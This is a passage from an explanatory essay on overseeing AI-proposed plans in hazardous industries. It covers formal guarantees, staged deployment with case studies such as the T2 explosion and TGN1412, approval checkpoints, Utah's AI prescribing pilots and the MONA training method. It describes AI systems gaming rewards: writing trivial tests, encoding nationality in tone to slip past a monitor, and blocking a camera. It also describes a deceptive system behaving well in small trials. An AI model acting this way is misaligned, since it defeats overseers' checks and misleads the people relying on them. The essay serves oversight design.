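Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because test results hold only under similar conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate on those roads is probably low. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars, and the figure would then no longer apply. Theory can help in conditions that haven't been tested. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but bridge builders also learned from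 decades of collapses, and nobody wants to learn from similar failures of irreversible AI plans.

One difficulty is that the world is already dangerous, so a specification can't simply demand a low probability of harm. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests limiting harm relative to doing nothing:

P(harm if the plan goes ahead) − P(harm if nobody acts) ≤ chosen limit.

Suppose a corroded tank has a 5% chance of leaking this year, and a plan to drain it carries a 3% chance of a spill. A rule capping risk at 1% would forbid the plan, but the relative rule would allow it because draining the tank lowers the risk by two percentage points.

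Under the relative rule, small added risks build up over many plans, so the overseer also needs a limit on the total. Somebody must also define "doing nothing", as Krakovna and colleagues found when they chose baselines for side effects. Halfway through a reactor batch, doing nothing could mean stopping the pump or leaving it running. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan, so the probability without the plan always comes from the model.

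### A British programme changes course

Ammann directs the largest public effort to build these tools, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to the French accident database of the same name). When the programme began in 2024, its aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that allows an action only if it comes with a valid guarantee.

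Ammann reports that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that any capable model can use, because AI had advanced faster than expected. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has made society's resilience the more immediate goal. The programme will apply its tools to cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The agency cancelled a planned call for projects to control physical systems, but existing ones will run to completion.

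The agency's stated reason for starting with software is urgency, and it still lists industrial process control and bioreactors among possible later uses. Software is also a much easier place to start, because a program is a mathematical object and its world model can be nearly exact. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. That is good evidence that proofs about code can hold up in practice. Similar evidence for chemical plants will probably take longer than the original plan implied.

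### The dispute over what proofs can cover

Andrew Dickson argues in detail against relying on such guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and that the physical systems behind the most serious AI threats are too complex to model accurately enough. Even with a perfect model, people couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A guarantee about a physical machine would also require people to keep inspecting the machine, since parts wear out and can be tampered with.

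Nobody seriously disputes that proofs are about models. Zheng and colleagues, who favour formal methods, write that even a verified property of a learned component provides practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. People disagree about how accurate a model has to be. The car's proof requires only confidence that the car can slow by at least 8 metres per second squared, not a precise prediction of its braking. The reactor's barrier function works without anyone knowing how fast the reaction will go. Many safety proofs can use a range of starting conditions instead of exact ones, but they then forbid some plans that would have been safe.

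This reply is convincing for hazards with simple physical limits, such as heat, speed or pressure. It is much weaker for a plan to release a modified organism, because there may be no comparable limit on what the organism does once it spreads. Any guarantee would cover only the possibilities included in the model, and including all of them would rule out the release.

Writing the specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally in general, although researchers have proposed definitions. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once. For a plant, the definition can be a list of limits on temperature, emissions and so on. But the chemists who introduced CFCs would have left ozone off any such list, so a valid proof that the limits were met would not have ruled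 out damage to the ozone layer.

The continual inspection Dickson demands is good practice. Ammann wants people to compare incoming observations with the model during operation, and to certify a main controller, its monitor and its backup as one system. Inspection is expensive, but a plant that handles explosive mixtures already needs it. Dickson's objections are therefore strong against a general promise that AI can do no harm, but much weaker against a guarantee that one reactor will stay below 110°C.

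### When proofs become cheap

Dickson also doubted that AI would do much to improve formal verification before becoming dangerous. That now looks too pessimistic on the mathematical side. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read every line to know that a proof is correct. By 2026, AI systems were writing much larger proofs in Lean.

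Proofs about machines could benefit in the same way. The work of verifying software has tended to grow steeply with its size, which has confined verification to small, critical components. If AI systems can do that work, an overseer could require a certificate for every new controller and reject any plan without one. The overseer could also ask for a simpler controller if the proposed one is too hard to verify.

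Mathematicians usually agree on exactly what a conjecture means before anyone proves it, but few plants have a specification that people have examined so closely. A specification such as "the temperature never exceeds 110°C" might refer to the thermometer's reading or to every point in the vessel. If the reagents were unmixed, a proof about the reading would be worthless, because other parts of the vessel could be hotter. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

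A powerful proof search also makes mistakes in the assumptions more dangerous. If one line of a model limits a pump to 1 litre per second and another requires it to deliver at least 2, the model allows no runs, so any claim about all its runs is trivially true. The search could then "prove" that any controller is safe. An AI system that looks for plans with valid certificates will tend to find such errors, much as creatures evolved in simulators found errors in the simulators.

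An overseer can guard against contradictory assumptions by requiring at least one example of a run that satisfies all of them, preferably a recording from the real plant. Past accidents provide a harder test. If the system can produce a valid certificate that the Griesheim batch would have stayed within its temperature limit when the technician switched on the stirrer, the model is missing something about how the reagents mix.

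## Staged deployment in hazardous industries

If a model leaves something out, people may find out only by running the real process. Hazardous industries therefore use *staged deployment*. They raise scale, power or exposure in steps, and the evidence from each step decides whether they take the next. The details differ between a chemical plant and a drug trial, but the procedure usually has five parts:

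1. A hazard review, in which people work out what could go wrong before anyone starts.
2. A trial small enough that its failure would be tolerable.
3. A holding period, long enough for harm to appear.
4. Criteria for moving on, which people fix before they see the results.
5. A way back if the results are bad.

An overseer can follow this procedure even if they can't predict the plan's effects as well as the AI system can. But it works only if the small trial resembles the large one in the ways that matter and the harm appears before the holding period ends.

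### Asking what could go wrong

The standard review in chemical plants is the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP. A team goes through the design one section at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" with each flow, temperature or operation. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent the harm. Here are some entries for the reactor described earlier:

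| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stirring | Motor fails or nobody starts it | Reagents collect unmixed, then react all at once | Pump stops if the stirrer does; stirrer can't restart by itself |
| Less heat | Jacket too cold | Reaction slows and reagent builds up | Pump stops below 55°C |
| More flow | Valve sticks open | Reagent arrives faster than it reacts | Narrow pipe limits the flow |
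| Other than the right reagent | Residue from the last batch | Reaction may not start | Test a sample first |

The first entry describes the accident at Griesheim. The team can find it without knowing why an AI system chose the recipe.

A HAZOP can justify a trial with the listed protections in place. It can't reveal a reaction that nobody on the team knows about, although a good team will ask what the mixture does at 150°C and find that nobody has measured it. Teams also tend to consider one fault at a time, so they can miss accidents caused by a combination of two.

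### One litre and 1,000 litres

Suppose the review is finished and a chemist tries the AI system's recipe in a one-litre flask. The plan adds half the charge per hour. If the reagent reacts as it arrives, the highest dosing rate that the jacket can sustain is

c(T − Tj) / 120.

T − Tj is how much cooler the jacket is than the mixture, as in the earlier dosing limit. The constant c is proportional to the area of wall per litre. A vessel of the same shape with 1,000 times the volume is ten times as long in every direction, so it has 100 times the wall area and a tenth as much per litre. In the full-sized reactor with limescale in its jacket, c was 0.6 per hour. In a flask of the same shape whose wall conducts heat equally well, c is 6 per hour. With the jacket 20°C cooler than the mixture, the flask can take the whole charge in one hour, while the reactor needs ten.

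| Volume | Shortest time for the whole charge, jacket 20°C cooler | How much cooler the jacket must be for the plan's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 1 hour | 10°C |
| 10 litres | 2.2 hours | 22°C |
| 100 litres | 4.6 hours | 46°C |
| 1,000 litres | 10 hours | 100°C |

The plan needs two hours, so it passes easily at one litre but fails at 1,000 litres. With the jacket at 40°C, the mixture in the large reactor would exceed 110°C after about 98 minutes. Holding it at 60°C would require a jacket at −40°C.

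A chemist can foresee a cooling problem in the full-sized plant by recording how much colder than the batch the flask's jacket had to be. If the difference was ten degrees at one litre, it would have to be 100 degrees at 1,000 litres, and a ten-litre trial would check that the requirement grows this way. The chemist would learn almost nothing about the plant from recording only that the batch stayed at 60°C.

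Engineers can also make the flask cool as slowly as the reactor by keeping its jacket only 2°C cooler than the mixture. The jacket then cools the mixture by 12°C per hour, the same rate the reactor's jacket achieves when it is 20°C cooler. The plan would then fail at one litre, where a failure does little damage. This method reproduces only the reactor's cooling. A stirrer that mixes a litre in seconds may still leave unmixed pockets in a large vessel.

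### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a batch reactor. On 19 December 2007, during its 175th batch, the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the company had not recognised that the reaction could run away.

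One of T2's owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. The batches sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2 then built a plant with a 2,450-gallon reactor, over 9,000 times larger. If the two vessels had the same shape, the large one had about 1/21 as much wall area per litre.

The tests had also never gone above 193°C. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had the recipe tested, a second and far more violent reaction began above about 199°C. In the plant, operators didn't start cooling until the mixture reached 182°C, and they had no backup if the cooling failed.

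T2 had repeated warnings from its full-sized plant. The first batch produced unexpected heat, so T2 added cooling to that step. In the fifth, the reaction went out of control, and the tenth also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the cause. After the eleventh, it told investors that the plant had started up successfully. At Batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and investigators found no record of a new hazard analysis.

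A consultant had advised a hazard and operability study, but the investigators found no evidence that T2 did one. They thought a thorough study would probably have revealed the need to test the reaction further and to learn the limits of the cooling and the pressure relief. T2 had also sized the reactor's pressure relief for normal operation and set it to open at 400 pounds per square inch. If it had been set to open at 75, it would probably have vented the first reaction before the second could begin, but once the pressure reached 400, no relief opening was likely to be large enough to save the reactor.

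T2 therefore had something like stages, but no criteria for moving between them. A rule requiring a return to the laboratory after any unexplained heat would have stopped production at Batch 1.

### What a clean record proves

By the time of the explosion, T2 had made 133 batches at the larger size without destroying the reactor. To see how little this proves, suppose each run has the same independent probability p of failing. The probability of n runs without a failure is

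(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1% and n is 300, this is about 5%, which is why 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%. The highest rate that a clean record allows is roughly 3/n:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 133 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At T2's final pace of three batches a week, a 2.2% failure rate would have meant an explosion about every 15 weeks. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would have taken about 190 years at that pace.

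Even these figures are optimistic, because they are valid only if future runs resemble past ones. T2's 110 laboratory batches put an upper bound of 2.7% on the failure rate, but only for one-litre batches. The production batches may also have differed from one another. The investigators listed mineral scale in the cooling system among the possible causes, and scale thickens from batch to batch.

Near misses are more informative. Three unexpected temperature rises in ten batches are strong evidence, available before any explosion, that the staff don't understand the process.

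### Raising a reactor's power

Nuclear engineers can change the scale of a trial without building another plant by running the same reactor at low power. The US nuclear regulator's guide *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (NRC, 2013) describes the sequence. Staff test what they can before loading fuel, then load it, start the chain reaction, test at low power and raise the power in steps. This order should ensure that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Faults are also easier to repair at low power, because the fuel has built up fewer radioactive products.

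The tests have a second purpose, which is to check the models that engineers use to predict accidents. This matters because some hazards grow unevenly with power. The equation from the earlier xenon example gives these amounts at different powers, relative to the amount while running at full power:

| Power | Xenon while running | Highest level after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
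| 80% | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Operators who shut down a reactor from 25% power and restarted it a few hours later would hardly notice the extra xenon. After a shutdown from full power, the amount of xenon doubles. The low-power test can't show them this doubling, but it can confirm the equation that predicts it.

Flamanville 3, a large new reactor in Normandy, needed regulatory approval at two points between its first chain reaction, on 3 September 2024, and full power. According to *Flamanville EPR* (2025), an announcement by France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, the operator EDF had to submit test results before going above 25% power. The results had to show that the core's monitoring and protection system was available and that the core behaved as designed. Going above 80% required another application. ASNR also examined how the reactor responded when its turbine tripped and when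 it lost all outside power. ASNR approved the second step on 12 December 2025, and the reactor reached full power two days later, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025).

These 15 months revealed leaking valves and clogged heat exchangers but were too short to reveal wear that takes years to develop. Taishan 1 in China, a reactor of the same type, began commercial operation in 2018. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* reports that radiation in its cooling circuit rose in 2021, during its second production cycle, because of damaged fuel rods. China's environment ministry said about five of the more than 60,000 rods were damaged. Inspections found mechanical wear, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021*. EDF decided to give Flamanville reinforced fuel after its first long shutdown, so Taishan 1 in effect served as a trial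 for Flamanville. Taishan 2 had already been in commercial operation since 2019 when the damage appeared, too early to benefit from such a trial.

### Flying a little faster each time

Test pilots expand an aircraft's *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it is safe to fly. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear off a wing within seconds. At each speed, the crew shake the wing slightly and engineers measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. Flutter begins when the damping reaches zero.

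Suppose damping is 5% at 300 knots, 4% at 330 and 3% at 360. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 450 knots, so the crew might try 375 next and then measure again. If the vibration lasts too long, the pilot slows down. On some aircraft the damping drops sharply within a few knots, so engineers also calculate the flutter speed beforehand and keep the steps small.

The results apply only to the aircraft as tested. Hanging a fuel tank under the wing changes how the wing vibrates, so engineers may have to repeat some of the tests.

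Flight-envelope tests don't reveal metal fatigue. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in early 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin failed after about 3,000 flights, counting both real and simulated ones.

In the manufacturer's own fatigue test, the cabin section lasted about 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier subjected that section to much higher pressure, which strengthened the metal at its weak points. The test was long enough, but the section was more resistant to fatigue than the ones that carried passengers.

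### First doses in people

On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, to people for the first time. They used a dose about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six men received the drug and two a placebo, with ten minutes between infusions.

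Severe headaches began in five of the six men who received the drug 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, with a median of 60. Under the trial's dosing schedule, an hour after the first infusion began, the staff had already treated six of the eight volunteers and were due to start on the seventh. All six men who received the drug were critically ill within 16 hours. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

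The trial used a small dose and few volunteers, but had almost no holding period. After the accident, a British expert group recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The wait is only informative if that person receives the drug. If the researchers had waited after the first man but had assigned the placebos at random, there would have been a one in four chance that he stayed healthy because he had received a placebo.

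Detection was also slow because, under the trial's protocol, blood samples went to an outside laboratory. Eight hours after the infusions, the men's lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had fallen by about 97%, but the doctors did not have the results as the men got worse.

Researchers later found that monkeys were also the wrong model, because some of their immune cells lacked the molecule that the antibody targets on the same cells in people. A small fraction of a dose that is safe in monkeys can therefore still be a large dose for people. Developers of such drugs now often start from the smallest dose they expect to have any effect in people.

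A successful first trial permits a slightly higher dose or a trial in patients, but it can't rule out rare reactions. Even if 3,000 people take a drug without a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could be one in 1,000.

### Mosquitoes that nobody can recall

The World Health Organization recommends introducing genetically modified mosquitoes in four phases. Researchers start in the laboratory, then run confined trials in large outdoor cages or isolated places. Open releases of increasing size follow, and monitoring continues after a country adopts the technology. If the modification dies out by itself, researchers can end a trial by stopping releases.

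A *gene drive* removes this way back. An ordinary gene passes to half of a carrier's offspring. Some gene drives work by cutting the matching chromosome, so that the cell copies the drive into the gap and nearly all the offspring inherit it. Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene. If mosquitoes mate at random, a share q(1 − q) of all copies are normal ones paired with a drive. If 95% of those convert, then in each generation q grows by

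0.95 × q(1 − q).

| Generation | Share of genes that carry the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 19% |
| 12 | 94% |

Twelve generations of mosquitoes can take less than a year. The calculation assumes that modified mosquitoes breed as well as wild ones and that no resistance evolves, so a real gene drive might spread more slowly or stall. But even a small release can spread the drive through a much larger population.

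For drives that spread this easily, the WHO therefore counts even an outdoor cage as the first stage of release if the target species lives nearby, because a few escaped mosquitoes could establish the drive. The strictest decision comes before the insects leave the indoor laboratory. After that, testing becomes a series of expanding releases. The WHO also warns against abandoning a trial after the first release without good cause, since researchers would then miss the long-term effects.

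Researchers have switched off some gene drives in laboratory fruit flies, but recalling one from a wild population would be much harder. A more practical precaution is to release a self-limiting version first. Researchers can then learn how the modified insects survive and mate, but not what happens when the modification is everywhere and permanent. Delaying a drive meant to control malaria also does harm, because the disease kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

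### Harm slower than any stage

A holding period has to be longer than the delay before harm appears, but people have to choose its length before they know what the harm is. They can base it on the timing of hazards they understand, such as immune reactions, but they have to guess for unknown ones.

Thalidomide, a sedative that barely affected laboratory rodents even in huge doses, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Taken roughly three to five weeks after conception, it could severely damage the fetus, but the damage typically became visible only at birth, about eight months later. By the time doctors recognised the pattern in 1961, the drug had harmed about 10,000 babies. A larger trial in adults who weren't pregnant would not have revealed this harm. If the drug harmed a fifth of babies exposed in the critical weeks, a low estimate, a study of 20 such pregnancies would have had a 99%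 chance of including at least one harmed baby. Deliberately exposing pregnant women would have been unethical, but developers could have tested pregnant animals of several species and followed early users who became pregnant.

CFCs would have passed almost any trial, because the damage depended on the world's total emissions and happened in the stratosphere. A city that tested them in its refrigerators for ten years would have found them safe. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later. Stopping production could reverse the damage only slowly, because one of the main CFCs survives in the atmosphere for about a century on average, and about 60% of any amount is still there after 50 years.

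Holding periods quickly become impractical when harm is slow to appear. Scaling up a thousandfold in tenfold steps takes three holding periods, or 30 years if harm takes ten years to appear. Engineers try to shorten the wait with accelerated tests, as the Comet investigators did with their water tank. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, so steel kept 40°C hotter than usual might corrode 16 times as fast and show ten years of damage in seven and a half months. But the heat may also start a different kind of corrosion, or prevent the kind the test is meant to measure.

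### Stages for an AI planner

Staged deployment works almost as well for a fixed recipe proposed by an AI system as for a chemist's, because the chemicals react the same way whoever wrote it. The main difference is how the system chose the recipe. Suppose it tries 1,000 recipes in one-litre flasks and selects the fastest. Flasks cool well, so the search will favour recipes that release heat quickly, which are the most dangerous at 1,000 litres. The overseer should have the system search under the full-sized plant's cooling conditions, for example by using the flask with the 2°C limit.

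A controller that chooses actions as it runs is harder to deploy in stages. It may never have been exposed to the slow temperature changes of a large vessel, so its good behaviour in a flask may not carry over. A deceptive system could also behave well in small trials to reach the large ones. Passing a test this way doesn't require intent, since Ofria's digital organisms had none and passed theirs by responding to its unusual inputs. An overseer can't easily hide the size of the plant from a controller, because the vessel's heating and cooling reveal it, so a clean record in small trials is weak evidence about the large plant. A dosing limit that a separate shield enforces would help more, provided engineers have adjusted the limit to the larger vessel.

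Developers also replace AI systems often. At three batches a week, 300 clean runs take nearly two years. If the developer updates the controller every three months, no version completes more than about 40 runs, and even 40 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about 7%. Combining the runs of all the versions would repeat T2's mistake of counting batches made with different recipes as a single record. The overseer can freeze the controller until the stages are complete, or approve a recipe that stays the same when the AI system changes. A frozen controller misses improvements, including safety fixes, so someone has to decide which changes restart the count.

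If 1,000 plants install the same controller on the same day, their runs aren't independent, and a fault that appears only in hot weather could affect all of them in the same week. It is safer to install it in one plant first and wait through a summer, much as driverless-car companies launch in one city at a time.

An AI system may also propose plans faster than staff can monitor their trials. If it proposed 50 plans a day and each trial lasted a month, 1,500 trials would be under way at once. If several of them shared a cooling system or a river, the staff might not be able to tell which one caused a problem. The overseer would have to limit the number of trials, which would sacrifice some of the system's speed.

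Some plans can't be fully tested on a small scale. A gene drive that spreads by itself can't be confined to a small release, and a small trial of a new refrigerant can't reveal harm that depends on worldwide use. People can still test parts of such a plan, or try a version that dies out, and compare the results with what the models predicted. Someone then has to decide in advance whether to go ahead with what remains untested. One option is to wait, since they could still act later with better evidence.

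## Rules for approving, pausing and stopping a plan

An overseer who delays an irreversible step to wait for better evidence can still approve it later. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in a 1974 paper on developing wild land, and Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year. When people will learn more later, an irreversible step has to be better than both waiting and never taking it.

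Suppose an AI system proposes releasing a modified bacterium to clean a polluted lake. There is a 70% chance that the bacterium is harmless, in which case it brings £1 million of benefit in the first year and £9 million after that. Otherwise it does £20 million of damage, and nobody can remove it. A one-year laboratory study would show whether the bacterium is harmless.

| | Harmless (70%) | Harmful (30%) | Average |
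|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | +£10m | −£20m | +£1m |
| Study for a year, then release if harmless | +£9m | 0 | +£6.3m |

An overseer who compared releasing now only with never releasing would approve the plan and give up £5.3 million on average. The overseer should wait if

chance of harm × chance that waiting reveals it × size of the harm > expected benefit lost by waiting + harm done by waiting.

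Here the left side is 0.3 × 1 × 20 = £6 million and the right side is 0.7 × 1 = £0.7 million. Suppose the pollution would do £6 million of damage during the year of study, and releasing the bacterium at once would prevent it. The right side rises to £6.7 million, so the overseer should release it now, despite the 30% chance of harm.

Waiting is also pointless if the overseer learns nothing from it. If the damage takes ten years to appear and the study has only a one in ten chance of revealing it, the left side falls to £0.6 million, and releasing now is slightly better even if waiting does no harm. An overseer who postpones a decision should be able to name a measurement that might change it.

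Nobody knows that a new organism has a 30% chance of doing harm, but the overseer can calculate how high the chance must be for a study to be worthwhile. If the study is perfect and waiting does no harm, the threshold is about 5%, and people may agree that the chance is higher than that. The overseer should also estimate the losses from delay independently of the AI system, because if the system searches for plans that win approval, the search will favour plans whose urgency the system has overestimated.

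### Asking while the answer can still be no

Only a few steps in a plan warrant close analysis. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its governance framework for AI agents, tells organisations to require human approval at chosen checkpoints, which cover high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 likewise favoured matching review to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing it as a system proves reliable.

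Such rules let a supervisor spend more time on the plans that need it. A supervisor who gives each of 50 daily plans ten minutes spends 500 minutes. If only five are irreversible, the supervisor could spend an hour on each of those and still have 200 minutes for the other 45.

A request for approval is useful only if the overseer can still safely refuse. Suppose an AI system mixes two reagents that will overheat unless someone neutralises them within ten minutes, then asks for permission to neutralise them. The overseer has to agree, because the irreversible step was the mixing, which the system did without asking. The system should request approval before mixing the reagents, at the last point when a refusal would leave the plant safe.

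Reviewing a step afterwards can work if there is still time to undo it. A supervisor who reads the log every morning can correct a storage temperature that would take a week to spoil the product, but would read about the stalled reactor many hours after its 50 minutes had run out.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the rule should normally treat that as a refusal. If waiting is dangerous, the system should move the plant to a safe state that the overseer approved beforehand. Staff, not the AI system, should decide which steps are reversible, and should treat a step as irreversible if they don't know. They also have to consider the effect of repeating a step, since one batch of the acidic recipe does negligible damage to the reactor wall but a few thousand destroy it.

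Relaxing review because a system has performed well is risky. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents and found stronger evidence that agents can act in a wider range of settings than evidence that they can recover from errors there. Researchers often test recovery only in settings they can fully reset. Zhu and Cai suggest widening an agent's authority only with evidence that people can detect failures, recover safely and keep control. By that standard, reviewers shouldn't let a system take an irreversible step just because it has successfully completed 1,000 reversible ones.

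### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how quickly it can loosen review. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults, using health information and photographs of the face. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for the company but doesn't endorse the technology.

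ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of doctor review. In the first stage, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample.

Because these stages count patients, their length depends on how fast people sign up:

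| New patients per day | Advance approval ends | Review of every prescription ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Day 5 | Day 30 |
| 5 | Day 20 | Day 120 |
| 2 | Day 50 | Day 300 |

Acne creams often take two or three months to work. At 20 patients a day, doctors would stop approving prescriptions in advance less than a week after the first patient started using a cream, and would stop reviewing every prescription before anyone had completed a typical course.

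That is probably acceptable for the most common harm, irritated skin, because it usually shows within days or weeks and patients can stop using the cream. Nolla also checks in with patients weekly and sends the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

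The schedule gives much less protection against slow or rare harm. Doctors should not prescribe tazarotene, an acne cream, during pregnancy, and any damage to a baby might become visible only months later. Even if the first 600 patients had no serious reaction, the true rate could be almost 0.5%. A safer rule would count patients who have finished three months of treatment instead of those who have signed up.

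Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, doctors would disagree with about 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage, and would usually catch them within a day. If the weekly sample then covered a tenth of prescriptions, doctors would miss about nine in ten of the later prescriptions they would have disagreed with.

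In another Utah pilot, the company Legion must meet a standard before advancing to each new stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it must show more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests, which doctors review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This prevents a poor system from advancing just by treating enough people. But agreement shows only that a doctor would have made the same choice, so it can't reveal harm that doctors also fail to foresee.

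The campaign group Public Citizen objects to this type of design, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But under continuous review, people approve one routine case after another and stop paying attention. Sampling is a reasonable compromise for a cream that patients can stop using, though it would be a poor one for surgery.

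Regulators can also hear about a plan too late. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports, and the incidents reported so far posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. Board members did help develop the separate Nolla pilot.

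### Rewarding foresight instead of results

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes training AI systems on judgements of whether an action looks sensible, made before its outcome is known. A doctor makes this kind of judgement when checking a prescription before the patient takes it.

Ordinary *reinforcement learning* rewards a system for its actions and gives each action credit for what follows. It looks for the action that maximises

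reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later.

The overseer must make that estimate without seeing the results. Suppose developers reward a reactor controller whenever the thermometer reads 60°C. Ordinary training could teach the controller to divert cold liquid past the thermometer, because it would then earn more reward from later readings. With MONA, those readings don't affect the reward for the diversion. The controller gets credit for it only if the overseer thinks it's a good idea. Training therefore doesn't encourage multi-step tricks, even ones nobody would have detected.

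Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

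In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then decided each case from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For example, it described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as possible without that information.

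The third was a simple grid game. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box there. Agents trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, agents that planned a few steps ahead could still do the task without cheating, but the cheating returned when the horizon was too long.

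The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers scored each summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it, and the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Even with a good simulator, rewarding each step according to its simulated outcome could bring back the same tricks. It is safer to keep the simulator out of training and use it to reject finished plans.

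One advantage of MONA for delayed harm is that developers can train the system without waiting ten years for a result. But it doesn't give the overseer any more foresight. If the reward is the yield of a single batch, the acidic recipe earns it immediately, and an overseer who hasn't thought of corrosion will approve the recipe. MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps much smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable damage. A controller might have to seek approval for each 1% of the reagent instead of the whole batch, but the release of an organism can't be divided this way.

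Scoring steps by the overseer's judgement can rule out good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later understood was brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn that move, because an overseer would have given it a low score. A plant might similarly miss a recipe that works for reasons no chemist understands. The overseer can recover some of these ideas by commissioning research before scoring a step, as long as the research doesn't consist of carrying out the plan.

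Giving up such moves makes little sense in Go, where a mistake can only lose a game, but it may be worth it to avoid an explosion. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those could do only limited harm. Their evidence comes from two-step language tasks and a toy game, so the method may not work as well in a plant.

### Stopping halfway

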